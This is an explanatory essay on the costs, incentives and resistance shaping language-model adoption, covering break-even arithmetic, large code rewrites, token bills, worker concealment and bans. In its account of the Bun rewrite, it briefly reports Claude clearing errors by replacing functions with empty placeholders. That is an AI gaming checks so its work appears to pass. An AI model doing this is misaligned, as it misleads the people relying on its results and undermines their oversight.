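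These cases are good evidence that attackers gain from using the models, but weaker evidence that every defender must use them. Many intruders get in through stolen passwords or old flaws, which an organisation can counter by requiring a second proof of identity and installing updates promptly. The pressure to use the models is greatest on people who write widely used software or design cryptography. A small shop can leave the search for new flaws to its suppliers, so it may depend on language models for its security without using one itself.

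Rival governments face a similar problem, but they can negotiate. Milner and Solstad studied two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such spending shows that officials expect an advantage, or fear that a rival will get one, but it doesn't show that the models have delivered one.

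Governments have sometimes agreed to limit an arms race. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship fleets, which saved all of them money. The treaty lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936. An agreement to limit military use of language models would be harder to enforce, because battleships are easy to count, while an intelligence agency can run a model on ordinary servers where no inspector would see it. Even so, rivalry between armies gives a tax office or a school no direct reason to adopt the models.

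### Employers' orders and bundled software

Even if an employer is free not to adopt language models, its employees may have to use them unless they can change its mind or are willing to leave. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that using AI was a basic expectation and would be part of their performance reviews. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI could not do the work.

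Orders like this raise usage figures, but employees can comply by opening a chatbot every day and working as before. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the order to double output had little effect by itself. A mandate is therefore much better evidence of what managers believe than of what the tools achieve. It can also create a positional contest inside the firm, if colleagues compete for a fixed number of promotions and managers reward visible use of AI.

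Software companies can spread the models even when no one requires people to use them. In early 2025, Microsoft and Google added AI assistants to widely used office subscriptions and raised the prices. That October, Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly that they could keep a cheaper plan without the assistant. Customers who never chose an assistant may pay for it anyway, and start using it because it is already in their software.

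AI assistants, like encryption, have spread by being built into other products. But encryption works without any effort from the user, while a person can ignore an AI assistant for years, so including one in a subscription is evidence that it is available, not that people have adopted it. If people use a free AI feature but would not pay a dollar for it, they would lose almost nothing by refusing it.

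### Dependence

People may also find a language model hard to give up because they have lost, or never gained, the skills to work without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which 52 software developers did a learning task, some with AI and some without. AI did not make developers significantly faster, and those who used it scored 17% lower on a later test that everyone took without AI. If the scores followed a bell curve, the typical developer who had used AI did worse than about 77% of those who had not. The lowest scores came from people who had delegated the work to the model.

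*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that AI assistance makes people less persistent and harms their performance when they work independently. This could make dependence worse, because people who give up sooner without the model get less practice working without it.

In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, however, people who had used an assistant did no worse without it afterwards. People who use a model to understand a problem probably keep more of the skill than people who ask it for the answer. Short experiments can't show whether a month of practice would restore lost skills. They are better evidence about learners than about experts, who acquired their skills before the models existed.

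Many learners now start out using the models. The share of American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering whose abstracts contained AI-generated text rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 29% in early 2026, according to research that Contaldi cites. Some of those students may write well on their own, but others may never have learned to and would have to do so before they could work without a model.

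### If the pressure stopped

Applicants who depend on models may oppose a ban that would otherwise benefit them. Suppose both applicants in the example have used a model for years, and relearning to work without it would cost each of them 15. If the funder now bans models, each expects 50 − 15 = 35 in the next contest, compared with 40 if both keep using them. The ban still leaves both better off by the second contest, because they relearn only once but save 10 in every contest. But an applicant who plans to compete only once more would oppose it, and a funder who waits longer may face more such applicants.

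Adoption is easiest to reverse when people use a model only because of a rival or a boss. A scientist who posts thin papers to lengthen a publication list would have little reason to continue if hiring committees read only three papers per candidate. An employee who opens a chatbot to satisfy a manager would stop when the manager stopped checking. If software companies removed their bundled assistants, many users would probably not look for a replacement, since they never went looking for an assistant in the first place.

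Some adoption would last even without competition because people value the tool itself. A biologist who writes English with difficulty would still want help if nobody counted papers. Many of the programmers in METR's second trial refused to do half their work without AI, although no rival or employer was forcing them to use it in the study. In computer security, defenders could safely give up the models only if attackers did too, which is very unlikely.

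Usage figures count all these people together. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the pressure on some of them and see who kept using the model. An employer could do this easily by dropping its mandate in a random half of its teams while leaving the tools available. If use collapsed in those teams, the mandate had been producing most of the adoption. If use held steady, the employer would still need to find out whether staff were getting more done or had become unable to work without the model.

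## When is a language model cheaper than a person?

Running a task on a language model may cost only a few dollars, but it can still cost the employer more than having a person do it, because somebody has to check the output and redo the work when it is wrong. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours at a wage of *w* an hour. The model costs *c* per task, checking takes *v* hours, and the output is usable with probability *s*. If it isn't usable, the person does the task from scratch.

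Without the model, the task costs *hw*. With the model, the employer always pays for the model and the checking, and also pays for the whole task in the share of cases, 1 − *s*, where the output fails:

average cost with the model = *c* + *vw* + (1 − *s*)*hw*

This is less than *hw* when *c* + *vw* is less than *shw*. Dividing by *w* gives the break-even rule:

*s·h* > *v* + *c*/*w*

The left side is the working time that usable output saves on average. The right side is the time spent checking, plus the model's price converted into hours of wages.

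Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $60 an hour, for a total of $240. A model costs $12, and its output is usable 60% of the time. When the output isn't usable, the person does the task by hand, which adds an average of $96 per task. If checking the output takes one hour, the average cost is $12 + $60 + $96 = $168. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average cost is $258, which is more than doing the task without the model. The two options cost the same when checking takes 2.2 hours.

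| Change to the case with one hour of checking | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No change | $168 |
| The model is free | $156 |
| Checking takes half an hour | $138 |
| The output is usable 80% of the time | $120 |
| The model costs $84 | $240 |

Making the model free would save only $12 more, while halving the checking time would save $30 and raising reliability to 80% would save $48. The model's price would have to rise sevenfold to eliminate the saving.

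In the study of ordinary work by Mertens and colleagues, about 63% of the answers to one-hour tasks were usable. At that rate, even a free model loses money if checking each answer takes more than 38 minutes. The savings also depend on wages. At $8 an hour, the four-hour task costs $32 by hand and $32.80 with the $12 model, so a model that saves money in a rich country may not in a poor one.

The rule understates the savings from a model by leaving out the time that a failed draft often still saves, but it overstates them by assuming that the checker catches every mistake. If a $5,000 mistake got past the checker in 2% of tasks, it would add $100 to the average cost and turn the $72 saving into a $28 loss. People make expensive mistakes too, so the comparison should include only the model's extra ones.

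### When a computer does the checking

If a computer can check the output, *v* falls to almost nothing and the model can try again after each failure. If each attempt costs $12 and has a 60% chance of success, a usable result costs $12/0.6 = $20 on average, compared with $240 for a person. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads a task once may well misread it again. But cheap, automatic checking is a major reason some of the biggest reported savings come from rewriting existing software.

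In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes converting about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Programmers have to release memory by hand in Zig, and Rust's compiler catches many of the bugs that this causes. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time for 11 days in May 2026. The usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $900,000, more than five times as much.

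But Bun did not save $900,000, because Sumner would never have spent a year of his team's time on a rewrite. The new version was probably worth $165,000, since it fixes 128 bugs and uses much less memory in some tasks, and Bun is downloaded 22 million times a month. That price leaves out Sumner's own time and the security reviews that followed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

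Bun was unusually easy to check. Its developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so they could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The tests included more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner also had separate copies of Claude look for faults in every change. He still had to step in when Claude removed errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

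GitHub used Copilot to rewrite in Rust the software that runs its Copilot agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) maintains that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's accounting, it cost about $120,000 in tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers charge for) and took three weeks of his time. He estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

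GitHub promoted this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that Toub's colleagues connected the new code to other software and reviewed the work, so the full cost was higher than these figures. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub split the work into 128 pull requests with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. This let the team find problems in one component before moving on to the next.

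Engineer's Codex argues that new products, which have no old program to copy, are harder for agents because nobody can test in advance how an interface should feel or whether a feature should exist. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour of the old program. Anthropic and GitHub also sell coding agents, and a company whose rewrite failed would have little reason to publish what it spent.

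Anthropic says that moving a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, though such a project still needs a business case. Smaller jobs can cost much less. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* considers $12,000 affordable for a first attempt at converting a company's old software tests, but recommends cheaper models for later attempts. The attack on HAWK, which cost about $100,000, also suited a model because experts could confirm the flaw once it had been found.

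### Cheaper models and bigger bills

The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and after two years the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year.

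If prices fell 13-fold a year, the model in the example would cost 92 cents after a year instead of $12. But the average cost of the task would fall only from $168 to $157, because people would still spend as long on checking and repairs. Roodman and Bye themselves caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

Firms' bills have risen anyway, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper* (2026) gives the example of a unit of AI work whose price falls from $1 to 10 cents. If a job that used to take one unit now takes 50, its cost rises from $1 to $5. Many firms also buy the newest model instead of paying less for one that matches last year's best. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the best models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers made them bigger and had them reason for longer.

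Uber spent its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). The same article reports that the heaviest-spending businesses in Ramp's data paid about $7,500 per employee a month. In October, Apple cut the AI allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026).

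Whether these sums are worth paying depends on what the employee costs. An engineer who costs $300,000 a year costs $25,000 a month, so $1,500 of AI pays for itself if it raises the engineer's output by more than 6%. Apple's new limit is about $4,200 a month, which would require a gain of 17%, and $7,500 would require 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimated that coding tools raised software releases by about 30% in total. If output at the heaviest-spending firms rose by no more than that, they would at best break even.

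Light users need to save much less time to cover the cost. If an office worker costs $5,000 a month, a $20 subscription pays for itself by saving 0.4% of working time, or about 40 minutes a month. The Danish chatbot users surveyed by Humlum and Vestergaard reported saving about 3%. A cheap subscription can therefore be worth buying even if it gives a firm hardly any advantage over its rivals.

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that his team spends more on computing than on staff (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). But his team develops AI, so much of its computing may go to experiments that no employee could do by hand.

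### Paying for use or for results

Language models may be worth what they cost even at companies that limit spending on them. The limits suggest that managers doubted the value of the last few thousand dollars of use. Some managers had also encouraged waste. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Amazon had dropped its ranking and Meta was among the companies limiting use.

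Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing AI because a firm can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. This assumes that the extra use produces a lead, which is the point in dispute. An engineer with $1,500 of AI a month also still has substantial access to it.

An October 2026 experiment by Xu, Liu and colleagues, *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, tested whether using a coding agent more brings better results. Language models played employees who supervised the agent. Some were told to keep asking it for more work, and others to get a correct result cheaply. On software repairs, the first group used 21,100 tokens per task and succeeded 48.8% of the time, while the second used 9,400 and succeeded 48.2% of the time.

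Saving tokens lowered the success rate on the hardest repairs from 39.8% to 25%. On a four-hour task at $60 an hour, that difference is worth about $36 in staff time, probably far more than the tokens saved. A firm that gives every task the same small token allowance could therefore save money on easy work and lose it on difficult work. The simulation included no people, so it can't show how employees respond to rankings or limits.

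### The cost of setting a model up

The break-even rule covers one task, but a firm may have to spend a lot before the first one. In *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, Cappelli (2026) argues that the biggest cost of language models is the time and effort needed to configure them for an organisation and keep them up to date. Cappelli, a Wharton management professor who studies workplaces that introduce AI, finds that most of these costs come at the start, while the benefits are uncertain and may take years to arrive.

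If setting up a model costs $50,000 and each task saves $72, as in the example with one hour of checking, the firm needs about 700 tasks to recover its money. A firm with 50 such tasks a week would break even in 14 weeks. A firm with one a week would need more than 13 years, and would have replaced the system several times by then. This favours large firms and common tasks. A small firm can avoid most of the setup cost by using an ordinary chatbot, but its staff then have to supply the context each time.

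The rule also values every hour saved at the full wage, which is right only if the employer can use that hour. Cappelli gives the example of school principals who spend 20% of their time preparing reports. If a model took over the reports, each school would still need a full-time principal and would save no money, though the principal could do other useful work.

Cappelli also doubts that good models will inevitably get cheaper, because six suppliers control almost 80% of the market and electricity prices are rising. Roodman and Bye's figures are strong evidence against that doubt for models of any fixed level of ability. The doubt is better founded for firms that always want the newest model, since theirs are the bills that have been growing.

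### Can today's prices last?

AI companies might be keeping prices low only because investors cover their losses. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. With the same sales volume and costs, it could have covered that loss by raising prices about 3%. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so on the same assumptions OpenAI would have had to more than double its prices.

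Landymore writes that suppliers are effectively subsidising tokens. Investors are paying part of the companies' bills, but customers may still be covering the cost of the answers they receive. Blake puts OpenAI's projected cost of running its models in 2026 at $14.1 billion, or about $3.5 billion a quarter. If that is right, the company's revenue more than covers the running costs, and the losses come from other spending, such as developing new models. A supplier in trouble could cut that development before raising prices, though its models would then fall behind.

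If model prices doubled, the cost in the $168 example would rise to $180, still well below $240. But a firm spending $7,500 a month on models for each engineer costing $25,000 a month would need a productivity gain of 60% instead of 30% to break even.

The companies are also betting heavily on future demand. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, much of it for data centres. If demand falls short, data-centre owners may have to rent out spare computing power cheaply, as telephone companies did with spare cables after the dot-com crash. Prices could rise if demand keeps growing while investors stop funding new data centres or local votes block them.

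### If a large supplier failed

Customers of a failed supplier could switch to another company's model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top four companies were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. At a 25-point gap, people would prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time. With rivals so close, no supplier can easily raise its prices alone.

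Even if several suppliers failed, firms could still run open models, whose weights are published. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. Larger open models need more powerful machines, which firms can rent. Some firms have begun to switch to save money. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending work to cheaper models. The company aims to use open models for 60% to 70% of its AI work, up from 40%.

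A year's delay matters little for drafting a letter but a great deal for long projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, where the best success rate rose sixfold in less than a year. A firm that fell back on older models might keep most of its cheap writing assistance but lose much of what its agents could do. It would also have to pay for hardware or rental, retest its procedures and fix whatever no longer worked. Open models would keep improving only if their developers could still afford to train new ones.

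### Which work passes now

A language model is much cheaper than a person for rewriting software that has good tests, and for other jobs in which a computer can check whether the result is correct. It is also much cheaper for most short writing that the user can judge quickly. Someone who knows what an email should say can check a draft in a minute and discard it if it's bad.

A model can be worth trying even when it usually fails, if its failures are quick to spot. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take a professional about 25 hours on average, and by July 2026 the best model succeeded on 15.8% of them. Multiplying the two gives an expected saving of about four hours per project. Trying the model first would save money on average if the time spent checking its work, plus the model's price converted into hours of wages, came to less than that. This seems likely for an animation, which a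 client can watch in a few minutes, but less likely for an architectural model with faults hidden in its files.

Models tend not to be cheaper than people when checking the output takes nearly as long as doing the work. An auditor who must trace every figure to its source saves little by having a model write the report. Rare tasks that need expensive preparation also tend to be cheaper for a person to do, as are many tasks that people do for low wages. Heavy use of agents in programming is barely profitable at some firms, and a large price rise could make it unprofitable there.

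For most other users, having to check more of the output would be a bigger threat than higher prices. Reading all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code at 200 lines an hour would have taken 4,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that would have cost $600,000, five times the token bill, though perhaps still less than paying a whole team for a year or two. Firms or their insurers could insist on that kind of review after a few expensive failures in code that nobody had read.

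## Can public and workplace resistance limit adoption?

Americans have grown more worried about AI while using it more. According to SSRS, 52% told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, in June 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024. Pew changed its question between those two surveys, so the size of the rise is approximate. Younger adults use chatbots more than older ones but are more pessimistic about AI. Among those under 30, 48% expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

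A person's opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether they will use it, and resistance limits adoption only if it changes what people do. People may decline to use language models, customers may decline to buy what the models produce, staff and managers may keep working as before, and voters or governments may restrict building or use.

### People who do not use chatbots

About half of American adults say they never use a chatbot. Most of them are not interested, according to Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026). Lack of interest is a weak kind of resistance, because people who don't seek out a chatbot may still use a language model built into a familiar product. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Since only 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults, or more than a fifth of non-users, read the summaries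 without using a chatbot.

Refusal at work seems more deliberate. A Gallup poll found that half of American employees used AI in their jobs in early 2026, and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Among employees who had the tools but did not use them, 46% said they preferred to keep working as they do now, AlgeriaTech reports from Gallup's data. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* found that 26% of workers had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Pride was the most common reason for limiting its use, ahead of doubts about its accuracy.

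Fortune (2026) reported in April that a growing share of workers had given up AI tools because they feared losing their jobs if the tools succeeded. The report drew on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software. Some workers have probably stopped, but Gallup found regular use in the United States at a record high in February, so more people there seem to be starting than stopping.

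### Customers and AI-made work

People often rate work lower if they believe AI made it. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found that readers judging literary style favoured text with a human author's label by 13.7 percentage points. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also cites a study in which 565 people found identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when the label credited AI. Because the paintings were identical, differences between them can't explain the lower ratings. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the research instead compares different works by people and by AI, so a lower rating may reflect the work rather than the label.

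A low rating is weak evidence of what customers will buy, because the reader spends no money in giving it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used real payments in *Creative destruction*. Participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while a language model wrote the instructions for other games by itself. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each game for a minute instead of the plain version it started from.

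In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. Professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs but worse than the AI, although they had expected to beat it by 17 cents. The AI's lead did not clearly change when buyers were told who had designed each game. Across the studies, it was 6.8 cents when they did not know and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers who were not told could not work out who the designer was, and put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's.

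This is good evidence that buyers won't pay extra just because a person had the ideas. It is much weaker evidence about buyers who object to AI altogether, because an AI agent wrote the code for every game on offer, and because few people have strong feelings about a one-minute game by a stranger.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes research by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam on a large stock-image site that began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022, provided that sellers labelled them. Total sales rose by 39%, purchases of other images fell, and the number of artists working without AI dropped by 23%. Buyers who needed images for uses such as pamphlets and blog posts evidently didn't mind the labels much.

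Computer game players may mind more. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports an analysis of 9,879 games released in 2025 on Steam, a large online store. After adjusting for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, the analyst found that games disclosing AI use received about 53% fewer reviews. If sales fell by as much, a studio that would have earned $200,000 would lose $106,000, so AI would pay off only if it cut development costs by more than that. Disclosure probably does not explain the whole difference, because a studio short of money may be more likely both to use AI and to make a less appealing game. The analyst found no penalty among low-quality games and the largest penalty among accomplished developers.

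Customers can refuse AI-made work only if they know AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit unlabeled pictures they like to human artists, even when AI made them. Sellers often prefer not to tell customers. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 of 41 freelancers disclosed their use of AI only if the client asked, and three would not disclose it at all. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. Such rules give customers a choice, but they depend heavily on sellers' honesty when nobody can tell from the work itself whether AI was used.

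### Managers who don't know what to do next

Many companies have bought AI tools without deciding how their work should change. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner where human-resources executives discussed this problem with an Axios reporter present. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had gained. Others thought they might have to redesign whole workflows. Brian Elliott, who works with the consultancy that hosted the dinner, said that at almost every company, individuals had reported gains that never reached the organisation as a whole.

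These are anecdotes, some from consultants who sell help with the problem, but Gallup's data are consistent with them. In February, 41% of employees said their organisation had adopted AI, but Gallup found only limited evidence that AI had fundamentally changed how organisations work. Anthropic listed "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth when it filed to go public.

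Managers may not be able to resist for long. Peck quotes a recruiter who says some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their senior executives because they can't lead the change. The recruiter earns money when companies replace executives, so the figure may be too high. But if boards are doing this at all, managers' reluctance is more likely to delay the reorganisation than to prevent it.

### Workers who hide their use

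Workers have reasons to hide that they use language models. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, asked nearly 1,000 American office workers to judge an imaginary colleague. When the colleague disclosed using AI, participants considered that colleague lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project, even though the output was the same.

Fear of being judged can also make people use AI less. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images using recommendations from an AI system that was not a language model. An evaluator's opinion would influence who got more work at double the pay. Workers changed their answers to match the AI's in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator saw only their accuracy, but in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they made such changes. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to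 76.4%.

The workers knew that evaluators were supposed to care only about accuracy, but they were right to worry that using the AI's advice would count against them. When Almog later asked some of them to evaluate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

A chatbot is easier to hide than the recommendations in Almog's experiment. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* reports a survey in which 66% of office workers had done work with AI tools that they thought their employer did not permit. According to Fortune, 78% of executives in WalkMe's 2026 survey wanted to discipline workers for unapproved use. Surveys disagree on how common concealment is. In WalkMe's survey a year earlier, 48.8% of American workers and 53.4% of top executives hid their use to avoid judgement, according to Fortune (2025). Atlassian, however, found that about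 three in four respondents were open about it with managers and colleagues. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in a survey.

Workers often tell their peers, but not their managers, how they use AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) collects workers' accounts of this use. A teacher of young children deletes the many dashes that would give away AI-written observations. Another worker used AI for an entire database design, and colleagues now come to them for expertise. A third saved a day of work and used it for a long weekend. Surveys probably miss some of this use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's.

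Individual gains don't reach the company partly because workers hide them. The worker with the long weekend adopted a language model and became more productive, but the employer got the same work as before. Managers also cannot reorganise a process around time savings they don't know about. Stigma at work therefore seems to reduce firms' gains from the models more than it reduces use of the models.

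### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which house the computers that run language models. Voters approved 27 limits or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals favourable to data centres (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a new review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

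The measures varied in strength. Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones, some of which apply only to large data centres. Three moratoriums in Maine last only six months. Nine of the 40 results against data centres came from advisory votes with no legal force.

Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that utility costs and pollution were behind much of the voters' anger. People who vote against a data centre for these reasons can still use ChatGPT, because it runs on computers elsewhere, and the developer can move to another town. Local bans therefore affect adoption mainly by making computing scarcer or more expensive. That would hurt firms that use agents heavily, but even a doubling of model prices would add little to the cost of most office tasks.

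States could restrict data centres more than local governments can. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of people in Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres, favoured a temporary ban on new ones. If several large states stopped construction for years, suppliers might have to ration their newest models or raise prices. So far voters have shown that they will restrict building near their homes, but it is too early to know how much this will reduce total construction.

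### Bans on the models

A national law could restrict the models directly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban would restrict a few laboratories, but workers such as accountants could presumably keep using the models already on sale.

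On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block later that month after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The sudden ban let economists compare Italian programmers with those in countries where ChatGPT remained available.

The best-known result is also the least reliable. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The same developers' other activity showed no clear change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with one of more than 36,000 developers over four working days, and found no significant effect on total output. Less experienced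 developers produced slightly more during the ban, possibly because early ChatGPT often gave them faulty code.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal throughout Italy's ChatGPT ban and for several weeks before and after it. They estimated that losing ChatGPT lowered Italian developers' productivity by 6.4%. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes and pull requests, so the effect on finished software may have been smaller.

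None of these studies measures what happens when people lose language models completely. GitHub's Copilot was still available in Italy, and Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the ban began. A country that managed to block all language models today would probably lose far more, because agents now do much more of the programming. Blocking them would also be much harder, since people can run open models on their own computers. The Italian authority kept people away from ChatGPT only briefly, but it made OpenAI address its concerns.

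### How Amish communities choose

Amish communities in the United States have refused some common technologies for generations while accepting others. Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) reports that church elders discuss how a new technology might affect family, community and spiritual life, and that communities then experiment and compromise. They use telephones, for example, but keep them in sheds so that calls don't disturb life at home. When mobile phones arrived, some communities tried allowing them only in buggies. Amish furniture workshops have sophisticated tools powered by compressed air.

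The writer, an academic, would like scholars to judge language models with similar care. A university might let researchers use a model to find papers but make students summarise the papers themselves, so that they learn how.

The Amish way of life has considerable disadvantages. Their farms produce less, and they have to hire drivers for long journeys because they don't own cars. Children usually leave school at about 14, which closes off most professions. People who break the rules after baptism may be shunned. This discipline protects those who obey, because a farmer without a tractor has neighbours who don't have one either. A programmer who gives up AI agents while others keep using them has no such protection.

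The example is less encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict chatbots, because neighbours can easily see a car or a tractor but not what someone types into a phone. The compromises also suggest that refusal is harder where a community sells to outsiders. A workshop without power tools would struggle to compete on price, while a family doesn't lose customers by having no telephone in the kitchen.

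### Which uses people can restrict

One view is that resistance only delays adoption, because using a language model is private, cheap and hard to detect. The evidence for this includes office workers' use of forbidden tools and the rush to get around Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Conferences and archives have also had trouble detecting language model use, and have mostly limited how many papers people submit instead of how they write them.

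The other view is that rules, professional norms and liability determine where a technology ends up being used, even when it is available to everyone. Peck reports that some companies are putting off major changes because of security concerns. Banks, for example, worry about having to pay if an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consulting firm AlixPartners, says that companies that think they might be liable are stopping. This is one consultant's account, but it describes firms stopping even though no law forbids them to go ahead.

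Resistance can limit some uses of large language models more easily than others. A restriction is hard to enforce when one person can use a model alone and nobody can tell from the result. It is much easier to enforce when the use needs someone else's permission, signature or land.

| Use | Who could stop it | How easy it is to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Private drafting, translation and questions | Almost nobody | Very hard |
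| Office work | Employers, though they can't see personal phones | Hard |
| Selling AI-made pictures, books or games | Shops and buyers, if sellers are honest | Moderate |
| Agents that spend customers' money | Banks and payment companies | Fairly easy |
| Treating patients or representing clients without a professional | Licensing bodies and courts | Fairly easy |
| Building large data centres | Local voters and planners | Easy in one town, hard everywhere |

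Resistance can block some uses of language models within a profession but not others. Nobody can stop a lawyer from drafting a motion with a language model at home. But a court can hold the lawyer responsible for every citation in it, and can refuse to let a model argue a case without a lawyer. Such rules barely reduce adoption, but they limit the profession's productivity gains because a person still has to check the work.

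Liability rules that keep diagnostic models out of hospitals could last well beyond the few years in which people who refuse the models are supposed to fall behind. They might not last permanently, however. If courts came to treat ignoring an accurate diagnostic system as negligence, liability would push hospitals to adopt the technology.
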